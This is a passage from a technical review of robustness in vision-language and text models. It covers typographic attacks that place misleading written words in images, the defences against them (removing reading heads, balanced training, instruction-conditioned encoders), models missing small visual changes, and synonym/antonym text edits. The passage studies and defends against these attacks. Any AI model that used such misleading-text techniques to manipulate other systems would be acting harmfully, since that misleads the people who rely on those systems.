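All four LLaVA models use the ViT-L-14-336 encoder, which on its own chose the object only a third of the time. The largest still named the object in 85% of cases. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify the object, and a stronger language model can use it. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models also did better on separate tests of reading, so these models became more robust without getting worse at reading. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion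 parameters but scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

Handwritten and typed versions of the same word led to the same outcome for about 85% of photographs with the CLIP-type encoders and 81% with the vision-language models. This is reassuring for studies that use only computer-drawn text, at least for models not trained on such text.

### The cost of suppressing text

Having found the heads that carry words, Hufe and colleagues removed them. Their method, which needs no retraining, has three steps:

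1. Rank all heads by their attention to writing.
2. Starting from the top, switch off a head's contribution to the class token if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words.
3. Stop once accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by a percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that don't help.

The procedure removed at most about a tenth of the heads. The largest gain on the ImageNet test with misleading words was 22.06 percentage points, from 46.7% to 68.8%, for the ViT-G model. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.66 points. The largest loss on any ordinary test was 1.74 points, for a different model on photographs of aircraft.

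They also tested a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. Written labels lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22 points, and removing the reading heads recovered up to 19.3 points. The method suits this task because a model has little need to read text to judge whether a lesion is malignant.

The small losses on ordinary images understate the damage, because the right answer in all these tests is an aircraft, a dish or some other object. A model could lose its ability to read entirely and still score about the same. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the altered models "dyslexic" and recommending them for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the benefit of reading, which excludes any system that has to obey road signs.

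Switching off these heads is much like raising a threshold, because it makes text in the image affect the answer less whether or not the text is misleading, and regardless of what the user asked.

### Four tests on the same scene

On tests like SCAM, where writing is always a distraction, a model that ignores all text looks ideal. Waseda and colleagues built RIO-Bench to expose such models. They started with TextVQA, an existing set of photographs with questions about the writing in them. The photographs come from a collection that also lists the objects in each image, so the researchers could add questions about objects. With and without misleading text, this gives four tests:

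| | Original photograph | Misleading text added |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an object | Name the object | Name the object despite the added word |
| Question about writing | Read the text | Read the original text and ignore the added text |

Each of the 3,166 test photographs appears in all four, so differences in score can't come from differences between scenes.

For the object questions, the model chooses from four options. The three wrong options are at different distances from the correct one in a tree of categories. If the photograph shows a traffic sign, they might be "fire hydrant", which is closely related, and "house" and "boy", which are more distant. The word added to the photograph is always one of the wrong options.

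Misleading text is harder to produce for the reading questions, because they have no list of wrong answers. Waseda and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 suggest a phrase of the right type that contradicts the correct answer, such as "Go" for a sign that reads "Stop". They placed the phrase where it didn't cover existing writing. They also divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and excluded the one-third of positions closest to the relevant text, because even a person might not know which text the question meant if the phrase were placed there.

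They then compared three defences on six open models with between 2 and 13 billion parameters. The first prompts the model to describe the image's visual details before it answers. The other two are short training runs on 16,000 examples each, all with misleading text. "Ignore-text" training uses only object questions, while balanced training uses half object questions and half reading questions.

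| Model and defence | Object, original | Object, attacked | Reading, original | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, none | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Prompt | 96.6% | 76.1% | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Ignore-text training | 98.4% | 99.0% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| Balanced training | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Prompt | 94.6% | 78.7% | 50.5% | 46.2% |
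| Ignore-text training | 96.8% | 97.6% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| Balanced training | 97.2% | 97.0% | 53.2% | 50.5% |

Ignore-text training did slightly better than the alternatives on the object questions for both models, but it reduced their reading accuracy, by more than two thirds in LLaVA. Balanced training gave almost the same protection while preserving nearly all of their reading accuracy, which a higher threshold for using text could not do. The prompt helped less with misleading words, made both models worse at reading, and doubled the time needed to answer.

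LLaVA may still be able to read text after being trained to ignore it. Every question in that training had an object as its answer, so the model may have learned to answer any question by naming an object. When Waseda and colleagues asked a smaller LLaVA model for the name of a monitor with "iMac" written on it, the model trained to ignore text answered "computer monitor". After the same training, Llama-3.2-11B became worse at reading text in photographs but better on average at questions about charts, diagrams and documents. Training on object questions without any misleading words would show how much of the loss comes from the type of question alone.

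Balanced training has the opposite advantage, because half of its examples are reading questions from TextVQA, the source of the test questions. Some of the improvement in reading therefore probably comes from practice on similar questions. This seems likely for Llama-3.2-11B, whose accuracy at reading text in unaltered photographs rose from 65.5% to 81.3%.

### Ignoring the added word or ruling it out

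The results for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B contain an oddity. Without training, the model did worst when the added word was closely related to the object. After training, it did best on exactly those images, better even than on the original photographs:

| Training | No added word | Distantly related word | Moderately related word | Closely related word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 71.5% | 68.2% | 58.0% |
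| Ignore-text | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Balanced | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

A model that ignored the added word would score about the same in every column. The models probably learned to use the word as a clue. In both training and testing, the added word is always a wrong option, so a model can read it and rule that option out. This helps most when the word is closely related to the object, because it then removes the most plausible wrong answer. Four of the six models showed the same reversal after balanced training.

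Results on other data fit this explanation. Waseda and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on Typo-D, an existing set of two-option object questions with misleading words. Before balanced training, the model scored 94.9% without the words and 62.2% with them. Afterward, it scored 86.3% without them and 91.7% with them. Because each question has only two options, a model that has learned to reject the written one will be correct if it picks the other.

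The open-ended version of the object questions is a useful check because it has no answer options to eliminate. Its score is the share of answers that match an object in the image minus the share that match the added word. Balanced training raised Qwen's score on attacked images from 26.0 to 53.9, so the model became less likely to name the misleading word. Still, it could have learned that a word drawn on a photograph never names the object in it.

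That rule would often fail outside the benchmark, where a jar labelled "salt" usually contains salt. RIO-Bench has no images in which the added word is correct. Adding some would be an easy way to test whether the models learned to judge text or to distrust it. The benchmark's edits are also all harmless, since they never change the right answer. The reading scores show that the models still read, but a direct test for invariance errors would change the number on the sign and check that the answer changes too.

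The training and test images come from the same program, which draws the misleading text in a standard computer typeface. A model could therefore learn to ignore only text that looks pasted on and still read all other text. The sticky notes in SCAM would be a good test of this because they look like a natural part of the scene.

Balanced training doesn't seem to have harmed reading much elsewhere. Across four sets of questions about diagrams, charts, documents and infographics, Qwen's average score fell from 85.1% to 84.7% after balanced training and to 77.6% after ignore-text training. LLaVA-1.5-13B's average fell a little more, from 32.7% to 30.2% after balanced training and to 19.1% after ignore-text training.

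### Whether the encoder can solve the problem

Waseda and colleagues repeated balanced training on separate parts of two models. These are the scores on images with misleading text:

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5-7B, objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B, reading | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, objects | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 45.1% | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| Vision encoder | 83.8% | 38.4% | 62.3% | 78.1% |
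| Language model | 97.8% | 50.0% | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| Both | 97.9% | 53.3% | 98.5% | 85.3% |

Training only the language model worked nearly as well as training both parts, while training only LLaVA's encoder improved one skill and worsened the other. This makes sense because the encoder receives the image without the question. Its output is the same whether the user asks about the monitor or the writing on it, so the choice between reading the text and ignoring it has to come later.

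Waseda and colleagues conclude that modifying the encoder to suppress text is inherently incompatible with reading. This is almost true by definition for suppression, but their experiment is weak evidence about encoder training in general. Qwen's reading scores on both original and attacked images were identical before and after encoder training, so the training may hardly have changed the encoder.

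Two papers from 2026 test the idea further. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, look for reading heads without using labelled images. They don't know in advance which direction in a head's output stands for writing, so they try a large number of random directions. For each one, they calculate how much every patch contributes:

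contribution of a patch = A × (V − F)

A is the share of attention the patch receives, V is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the average of V over all patches, weighted by attention. If a head splits its attention equally between a patch with a word on it (V = 4) and a patch of sky (V = 0), then F is 2, the word contributes +1, and the sky contributes −1. Heads whose positive contributions come mostly from patches with writing are candidates for removal. The search takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

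This works better than earlier methods on CLIP itself. ViT-H/14's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 76.2% on a standard set of 1,000 attacked images and fell by 0.9 points on ordinary ones. The gains nearly vanished in vision-language models, where accuracy on RIO-Bench's attacked object questions rose by 0.0 to 1.7 points across seven models. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 70.1% to 71.7%, whereas balanced training had raised the same model from 72.4% to 98.7% in experiments by Waseda and colleagues.

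The difference probably comes from the class token. CLIP's answer depends on that token alone, so cutting off the heads that write words into it removes most of the problem. Many vision-language models use all the patch tokens instead, and the patches under a word still contain its letters. Hufe and colleagues warned that their method might be of limited use in such models for this reason. Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads for every patch, but they searched only the last fifth of the layers, by which point much of the reading may already have happened. They give no separate score for reading questions, so the effect on reading is unknown, though an intervention with so little effect on misleading words may also have little effect on useful ones.

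Westerhoff and colleagues found something similar when they replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that was more robust on SCAM. With the same language model and training data, the modified LLaVA was not clearly more robust than the original, and it performed worse overall.

A more promising approach is to give the encoder the question. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) convert the user's instruction into additional tokens, which the vision transformer processes together with the image patches. The same image can then have different embeddings for different questions. They had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet photographs, which gave about 16.4 million examples. They then trained the encoder to place each combination of image and question close to the right answer.

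Unlike Liu and colleagues, they measured both skills. To test reading, they drew the name of one ImageNet class on a photograph of another and asked for the word. Accuracy was 39.0%, compared with 10.5% for SigLIP 2, the encoder they started from. To test resistance to misleading words, they placed a wrong class name in the middle of each photograph and asked, "Ignoring text, what is the object?" Accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 48.3% for SigLIP 2.

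Both scores went up, so an encoder can read text for one question and disregard the same kind of text for another. But the encoder still misread most of the words, and a gain of three points against misleading text is small. The gain may also depend on the exact instruction. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, one version of the model scored 49.3% without an instruction and 68.2% with "Classify the main object". Mao and colleagues also warn that the text encoder that processes the instructions may not handle negation reliably, which could weaken an instruction to ignore something.

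For now, the strongest results come from leaving the encoder's information intact and training the language model to choose which parts to use. Conditioning the encoder on the question might still help with details that an ordinary encoder discards.

### Larger and more recent models

The evidence for balanced training comes from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models may need it less. Without any special defence, GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points on SCAM's handwritten words and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test was easy because it offered only two options. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, still fell from 96.1% to 72.4% on the object questions in RIO-Bench.

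*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill in six newer closed models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each of its 300 images contains two texts in the same place, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. The images test whether a model can set aside one text to read the other when the user asks for it. They aren't typographic attacks, because neither text is a false label for an object.

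Ten people read both texts correctly in 96.0% of the images. Most of the models read the outlined text about as well as people did, but none read the shaded text in more than 1% of images, even when given step-by-step instructions to ignore the outlines. But when the researchers shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which made the outlines disappear, the models read the shaded text correctly 94–100% of the time.

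The instructions did change how the models responded. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reported an average of 1.99 texts per image with them and 1.09 without. The second text they reported usually had no relation to the one in the image, so the instructions seem to have led the models to invent an answer. Sometimes a model got a few of the shaded letters right and guessed the rest.

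## Small visual details and small differences between images

A vision-language model may handle misleading words well and still miss a relevant change because it is small. Suppose a 3 on a speed sign becomes an 8 and the model still answers "30". There are three possible reasons:

- **Lost detail:** the change never reached the model, for example because software shrank the image first.
- **Unused detail:** the encoder represented the change, but the rest of the model didn't use it.
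- **Expectation:** the model used the change, but the familiar answer still had more weight.

The answer is the same in all three cases, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart.

| Reason | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | Supply the same region with more pixels | The answer improves |
| Unused detail | Train a probe on the model's internal numbers | The probe finds the change, but the scores for the possible answers hardly move |
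| Expectation | Compare those scores before and after the change | The scores move towards the right answer, but the familiar one still wins |

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the results of probes at the encoder, the projector and the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used probes to recover the coordinates of points in charts. The test charts contained combinations of coordinates absent from training, so a probe could not succeed by memorising positions.

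Testing an image at several sizes can help show whether a model gets a detail wrong because the detail is too small or because the model relies on what such images usually show. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg, each at 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels. If models miscount the legs only because the extra one is too small, they should do better on the larger versions.

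### Resizing, patches and token limits

Many encoders accept images of only one size, so software shrinks larger images to fit. The CLIP encoder in the LLaVA models accepts 336 × 336 pixels, so a photograph of 1,344 × 1,344 pixels shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, and letters 12 pixels high become 3 pixels high. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels, for its three bars and the two gaps between them, so it loses its shape.

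The encoder divides the shrunken image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch covers 56 × 56 pixels of the original photograph, which can hold several letters, and the encoder represents all those letters with one token.

A larger input size would help, but the computation required grows quickly. Doubling the width and height increases the number of patches from 576 to 2,304. Because attention compares every patch with every other, the number of comparisons rises 16-fold, from about 332,000 to 5.3 million. Developers therefore limit the number of image tokens, so very large images still have to be shrunk.

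Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested how much detail models lose in this way. They sorted questions about text in photographs by how much of the image the answer occupied. They then cropped the smallest square containing the answer, enlarged it, and gave it to the model with the original photograph.

| Model | Small text, photograph only | Small text, crop added | Large text, photograph only | Large text, crop added |
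|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

Small text covers less than 0.5% of the image, and large text at least 5%. Crops helped much more with small text, as we would expect if the models had lost the detail. But a crop also shows the model where to look, so the researchers measured attention. Models attended strongly to the right region even when they answered wrongly, so finding the text was probably not the main problem.

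A successful crop still doesn't prove that resizing destroyed the detail. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, examined 567 wrong answers from three models that zooming had corrected. They gave the models four kinds of second look at the region:

1. the tokens the model already had for it;
2. the same shrunken pixels, encoded again at the same density;
3. those pixels enlarged, so that they covered more patches;
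4. the pixels of the original image.

Each had a control that did the same to a random region of equal size. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised a purple object only when the researchers enlarged the shrunken pixels eightfold in each direction. Enlarging them added no information from the original photograph, so the colour had survived resizing, but the patches were too coarse for the model to use it.

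### Visibly different images with similar embeddings

Even with enough pixels, an encoder may represent two different images in nearly the same way. CLIP's training captions, for example, often leave out details such as which way a dog is facing. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of images that looked different but that CLIP represented almost identically. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

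The MMVP benchmark uses 150 of these pairs, called CLIP-blind pairs, with one question per image. People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%.

Higher image resolution didn't solve this problem. On a related test, where encoders matched pairs of images to descriptions, OpenAI's CLIP scored 19.3% with 224-pixel images and 20.0% with 336-pixel ones. Two other encoders did slightly worse at higher resolution. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine types of detail tested, colour and the state of an object.

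Vision-language models built on CLIP tended to struggle with the same types of detail that CLIP handled badly, with correlations above 0.7. Tong and colleagues concluded that the encoder could be a bottleneck. But the correlations are based on only nine categories. Also, two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, and a later part of the model could learn to use that difference.

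Later studies attribute more of the errors to the language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on six visual tasks, where they often performed near chance. Probes of the visual representations did about as well at every layer of the full model as on the encoder alone, so the information had not been lost. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated that failure to use encoded information caused 84.4% of errors in a LLaVA model and 70.0% in a Qwen model, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for imperfect probes.

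These shares probably don't apply to every kind of detail, because Veikherman and colleagues studied attributes of whole objects, such as colour, material and shape. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found contrary evidence for some images. Probes of the encoders did worse on images that had little effect on a model's answers. The same probes scored 0.86–0.91 on matched control images, so they weren't too weak. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) weakened the visual representations of three CLIP-based models and found that a language model can partly make up for a poor encoder.

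Part of the difficulty may be putting a detail into words. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models relied on names when they could match what was shown to a known concept, and gave unreliable or invented descriptions when they had no name for it. Training on the specific task improved visual comparison, so the researchers regard the failure as a learned shortcut.

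Models can miss or misname even conspicuous features. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) asked models how one object in a photograph differed from the others around it. GPT-4o scored 47.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and wrongly named features. It scored 42.6 when a red box was drawn around the object, so finding the object wasn't the main problem.

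### When the familiar answer wins

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* tested models on pairs of normal and edited images from the dataset by Vo and colleagues, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with three legs. In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen-3B gave the familiar count for the edited image, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For Qwen-7B, the share was 62.5%. These shares may be slightly too high, because searching many layers gives many chances to find a probability above 50%. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count.

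The researchers then tested which internal states affected the answer. They ran Qwen-3B on a normal image but replaced its state at the end of the prompt with the state from the edited image, one layer at a time. Replacing it after layer 26 shifted the score of the new count relative to the familiar one by 0.067 on average. The shift was 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer.

The state after the last layer determines the answer, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole edit. The scores are log odds, so the edit multiplied the odds of the true count by only about 1.35. If the model favoured "two" over "three" by 100 to 1, the extra leg would reduce those odds to about 74 to 1. The model responded to the leg, but far too weakly to change its answer, so the distinction between unused detail and expectation is a matter of degree.

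*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found similar behaviour with optical illusions. Many models kept their answer after an edit to the picture made the opposite true.

### Answers that survive blurring

The same study of visual ignorance measured how often answers depend on visual detail. It blurred every image from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were impossible to make out. Averaged across the benchmarks, Qwen-3B gave the same answer at every step for 32.2% of questions, Qwen-7B for 28.7% and LLaVA-7B for 48.1%.

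These unchanged answers aren't necessarily invariance errors. A blurred photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so the original label stays correct even when nobody could recognize the cat. The best response to a completely blurred image would often be "I can't tell", and a model that keeps its answer may be guessing from the question. Without any image, the three models still answered 34–38% of the questions correctly.

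In one example of this kind of guessing, Qwen-7B was asked what some cows were eating and answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the right answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation moved from what was in the picture to what cows usually eat.

The most striking result may have a less worrying explanation. RePOPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Under the strongest blur, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but accuracy on the unchanged answers, about half of the total, was 93.3%. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't find the object would keep all its original "no" answers, most of them correct, and change every "yes". It would produce roughly these figures even if it relied on the image whenever the image was clear. Separate results for "yes" and "no" answers would show whether this happened.

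### Benchmarks that ask what changed

A pair of images can test whether a model notices a specific change, whereas blurring removes evidence. Three benchmarks from 2026 use such pairs, with different kinds of images. *VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) uses photographs and drawings. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) also includes medical, industrial and aerial images, and *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses screenshots of web pages.

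| | VDiff-Bench | VLM-SubtleBench | DiffSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,756 questions | About 13,000 questions | 4,400 pairs |
| Task | Choose the real difference from four options | Answer a multiple-choice comparison | List every difference |
| Unchanged pairs | None | None | 500 |
| Human accuracy | Not measured | 95.5% | Not measured |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.6% | GPT-5-thinking, 77.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.7% of changes |

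Each VDiff-Bench question offers one true difference, two false ones and "no difference" as answer choices. Semantic changes affect the content, such as an object's position or colour. Low-level changes affect the whole image's colour, brightness, noise or texture. For the noise questions, the researchers added a random amount, with a standard deviation of 15, to every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

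| Model | Semantic | Low-level | Whole-image colour | Noise | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.0% | 40.7% | 87.1% | 5.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 33.3% | 21.8% | 45.3% | 8.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.7% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.5% | 8.7% | 1.4% | 7.3% | 5.1% |

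Grok's 5.3% accuracy on noise is far below the 25% expected from random guessing because it chose "no difference" 79.3% of the time. It chose one of the three described differences in about 31 of the 150 noise questions and was right in 8 of them, slightly less than the one in three expected from chance. This makes it less likely that Grok detected the noise but treated it as too minor to report. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, usually chose "no difference" for changes in whole-image colour, but was right about 86% of the time when it chose a described difference. Repeating the test without the "no difference" option would show how much each model had detected.

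Image shrinking could explain Grok's results. If software shrinks an image by averaging each 4×4 block of pixels into one, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 15 to 3.75. Fine texture also fades, but a colour shift across the whole image survives. This pattern matches Grok's scores, although Wan and colleagues did not test how Grok processes images. Shrinking can't explain why the three small models also missed colour shifts.

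Some VDiff-Bench scores are less impressive than they look. On questions about objects that appeared or disappeared, GPT-5.4 scored 61.7%, but a method that used only the capitalisation and punctuation of the options, without the images, scored 61.2%. The prompt also states that there is a real difference, so a model that follows this hint never needs to consider whether the images are the same.

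VLM-SubtleBench has a human baseline, measured on a tenth of its questions. GPT-5-thinking scored within a point of people on comparing emotions, but about 30 points or more below them on the order of events, the movement of objects and the movement of the camera. Some of these questions require reasoning as well as perception. For example, a model may have to know that a boat moves forwards to work out which picture came first.

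Kim and colleagues also varied the size of changes in simple drawings. GPT-4o needed a brightness change of about 25% to exceed 70% accuracy, and was close to chance when the change was 5%. The number of objects can matter too. GPT-4o almost always noticed a missing shape when there were four or fewer shapes, but was right less than 60% of the time when there were more than 32.

### False alarms on identical images

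DiffSpot changes one visual property of a web page, such as the spacing between letters, and checks that nothing outside the chosen element has moved. It creates its 500 unchanged pairs by rendering the same page twice. It tells models only that a change "may have been made", because telling them that something had changed would encourage them to invent differences.

| Model | Changes correctly named | Identical pairs with a reported change |
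|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.2% | 0% |

InternVL never raised a false alarm because it reported almost nothing. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same on VDiff-Bench, but Kimi reported changes in identical pages eight times as often. A benchmark where every pair contains a change can't show this difference. The two columns can't be combined directly into a d-prime because a hit requires reporting the right change, while any change reported in identical pages counts as a false alarm.

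Across the 13 properties, the number of altered pixels was almost uncorrelated with the share of changes models found (−0.08). Models often noticed altered words, which affect few pixels, but missed changes in the direction of a colour gradient, which affect many. This fits the idea that models do better when a change is easy to name, although 13 properties are too few to establish it.

Some of DiffSpot's changes are tiny. At the hardest level, letter spacing changes by 0.06 of the font size, which is about one pixel for 16-pixel text. DiffSpot has no human baseline, so we can't tell how many of the missed changes people would have noticed. The unchanged pairs are identical in every pixel, so they test whether models invent differences, but not whether they ignore harmless ones. Testing that would require pairs such as the same screenshot saved at two levels of compression.

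### Whether a model should notice noise

A little noise in a photograph doesn't matter when a model is identifying a bird's species. But VDiff-Bench tests whether models can identify what differs between two images, so when the difference is noise, "noise" is the right answer and "no difference" is an invariance error. This matters for models that check edited images. Wan and colleagues included smoothed faces in their test because users had complained that editing tools removed skin texture.

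Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every noise question correctly and also did better than Grok on semantic changes, so the results give no sign that insensitivity to noise helps a model concentrate on content. But those questions don't show whether noise disrupts the models on other tasks. A better test would give each model a clean and a noisy version of the same photograph, ask it to name the bird in each, and then ask what differs between them. A model that responds selectively would name the same bird both times and then report the noise.

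### Zooming in and its costs

When the detail is too small for the encoder, an obvious remedy is to zoom in. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues developed ViCrop, which uses the model's own attention to choose a region, enlarges it, and adds it to the original image. Keeping the original matters because some questions depend on the whole scene. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) compared the accuracy and cost of several methods:

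| Method | Passes through the model | Extra images encoded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zoom | 1 | 0 | 74.1% |
| ViCrop | 3 | 3 | 75.9% |
| ZoomEye | 124.2 | 123.2 | 72.1% |
| Fixed grid of enlarged regions | 1 | 4 | 74.1% |
| Training attention to find the right region | 1 | 0 | 76.6% |

The fixed grid supplied more detail but didn't raise accuracy, so choosing the right region seems to matter. ZoomEye took a lot of compute and was less accurate here, although *ConFoThinking* (2026) reports that ZoomEye does well on V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images. ConFoThinking's cropping method runs about five times faster.

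Training can also remove the need to zoom during use. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) generates questions and answers from small crops, then trains the model to answer the same questions from the full image. The resulting models did better than models that crop images during use, and needed much less computation. This training can teach a model to use the details that reach its encoder, but it can't recover details lost before that point.

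Some of the benefit of zooming may not come from extra detail. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in four families of models by masking the image to highlight the relevant region, without adding any pixels. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies of models trained to crop images while reasoning, which found that most of the improvement came from the model's own ability rather than from the crops. Replacing the right crop with a wrong one can test whether a model relies on the crop, because a model that does should then perform worse.

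Zooming is harder when the task is to find a difference, because the question doesn't indicate where to look. Kim and colleagues drew boxes around the areas where two images differed most in their pixels. GPT-5-main's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 86.5% on missing or added objects but fell from 84.5% to 77.8% on differences in image quality. Changes in brightness or blur can cover the whole picture, so the boxes often marked the wrong places.

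Some images, such as the shaded texts, must be reduced to fewer pixels before models can read them. *SemVink* (2025) found the same with pictures whose hidden content appears only in their overall pattern. At full size, the models' attention went to background details rather than the overall pattern.

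## Small edits to a text that change its meaning

A language model receives every word of a question, so a changed word can't be lost before the model processes it, as small letters can be when software shrinks a photograph. But the model may still give the answer that was right for the old wording. Replacing "large" with "big" rarely affects the right answer, while replacing it with "small", or adding "not", often reverses it. Experiments are easier to run on text than on images, because a program can look up synonyms and antonyms, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed people to check every altered digit.

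### Synonyms and antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether language models show the same tradeoff as image classifiers. They call sensitivity errors "fickle" examples and invariance errors "obstinate" ones. Starting with texts that the model labelled correctly, they looked for fickle examples by replacing any number of words with synonyms, and for obstinate ones by replacing a single word with its antonym.

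Nobody relabelled the edited texts in these experiments. Chen and colleagues assumed that replacing a word with a synonym preserves the label and replacing it with an antonym changes it, and they acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. "Competition" is a synonym for "race", but not in "the whole race of human kind". And if a speaker suggests going out to have fun, changing their description of the weather from "great" to "bad" leaves a text that still implies outdoor activities.

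To limit this problem, they chose two tasks where replacing one word with its antonym usually changes the answer. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Quora Question Pairs asks whether two questions are duplicates. They left out pairs whose label was unlikely to change, such as questions that already weren't duplicates.

In one example, the language model BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When "difference" became "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

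### Training a model to ignore synonyms

Chen and colleagues then trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with SAFER, an existing method for making models provably robust to word swaps. At each training step, SAFER replaces random words with synonyms and keeps the original label. The researchers measured how often an attacker could find a synonym edit that changed the model's answer, or an antonym edit that didn't.

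For RoBERTa on MNLI, successful synonym attacks fell from about 31% to 10%, while successful antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. For BERT, synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11% and antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. Both models showed the same pattern on the Quora questions. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the problem.

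Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between distance and meaning described earlier for images. Replacing several words with synonyms can move a model's internal representation of a sentence further than replacing one word with its opposite.

However, the tradeoff depended on the training method. A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, reduced RoBERTa's synonym errors on MNLI to 20% and left its antonym errors almost unchanged at 57%. For BERT on the Quora questions, A2T reduced synonym errors from 21% to 15% and antonym errors from 45% to 36%. SAFER removed more synonym errors than A2T in every case, so the harm may appear mainly when training makes a model very robust to synonyms.

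### Moving synonyms closer and antonyms away

The proposed remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both kinds of edit. For each training text x, a program creates one version with synonyms, x_syn, and one with an antonym, x_ant. The more successful of two variants minimises this loss:

−log f(y | x) + λ max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

The first part is cross-entropy, where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct label y (the paper leaves out the minus sign). In the second part, d is the distance between two internal representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of this part. The margin m is how much further away the antonym version should be than the synonym version. If m is 1, as in the experiments, and the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, the second part is 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9 before weighting. If training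 moves the two versions to 0.1 and 0.8, the second part falls to 0.3. The other variant penalises the two distances separately, each with its own weight.

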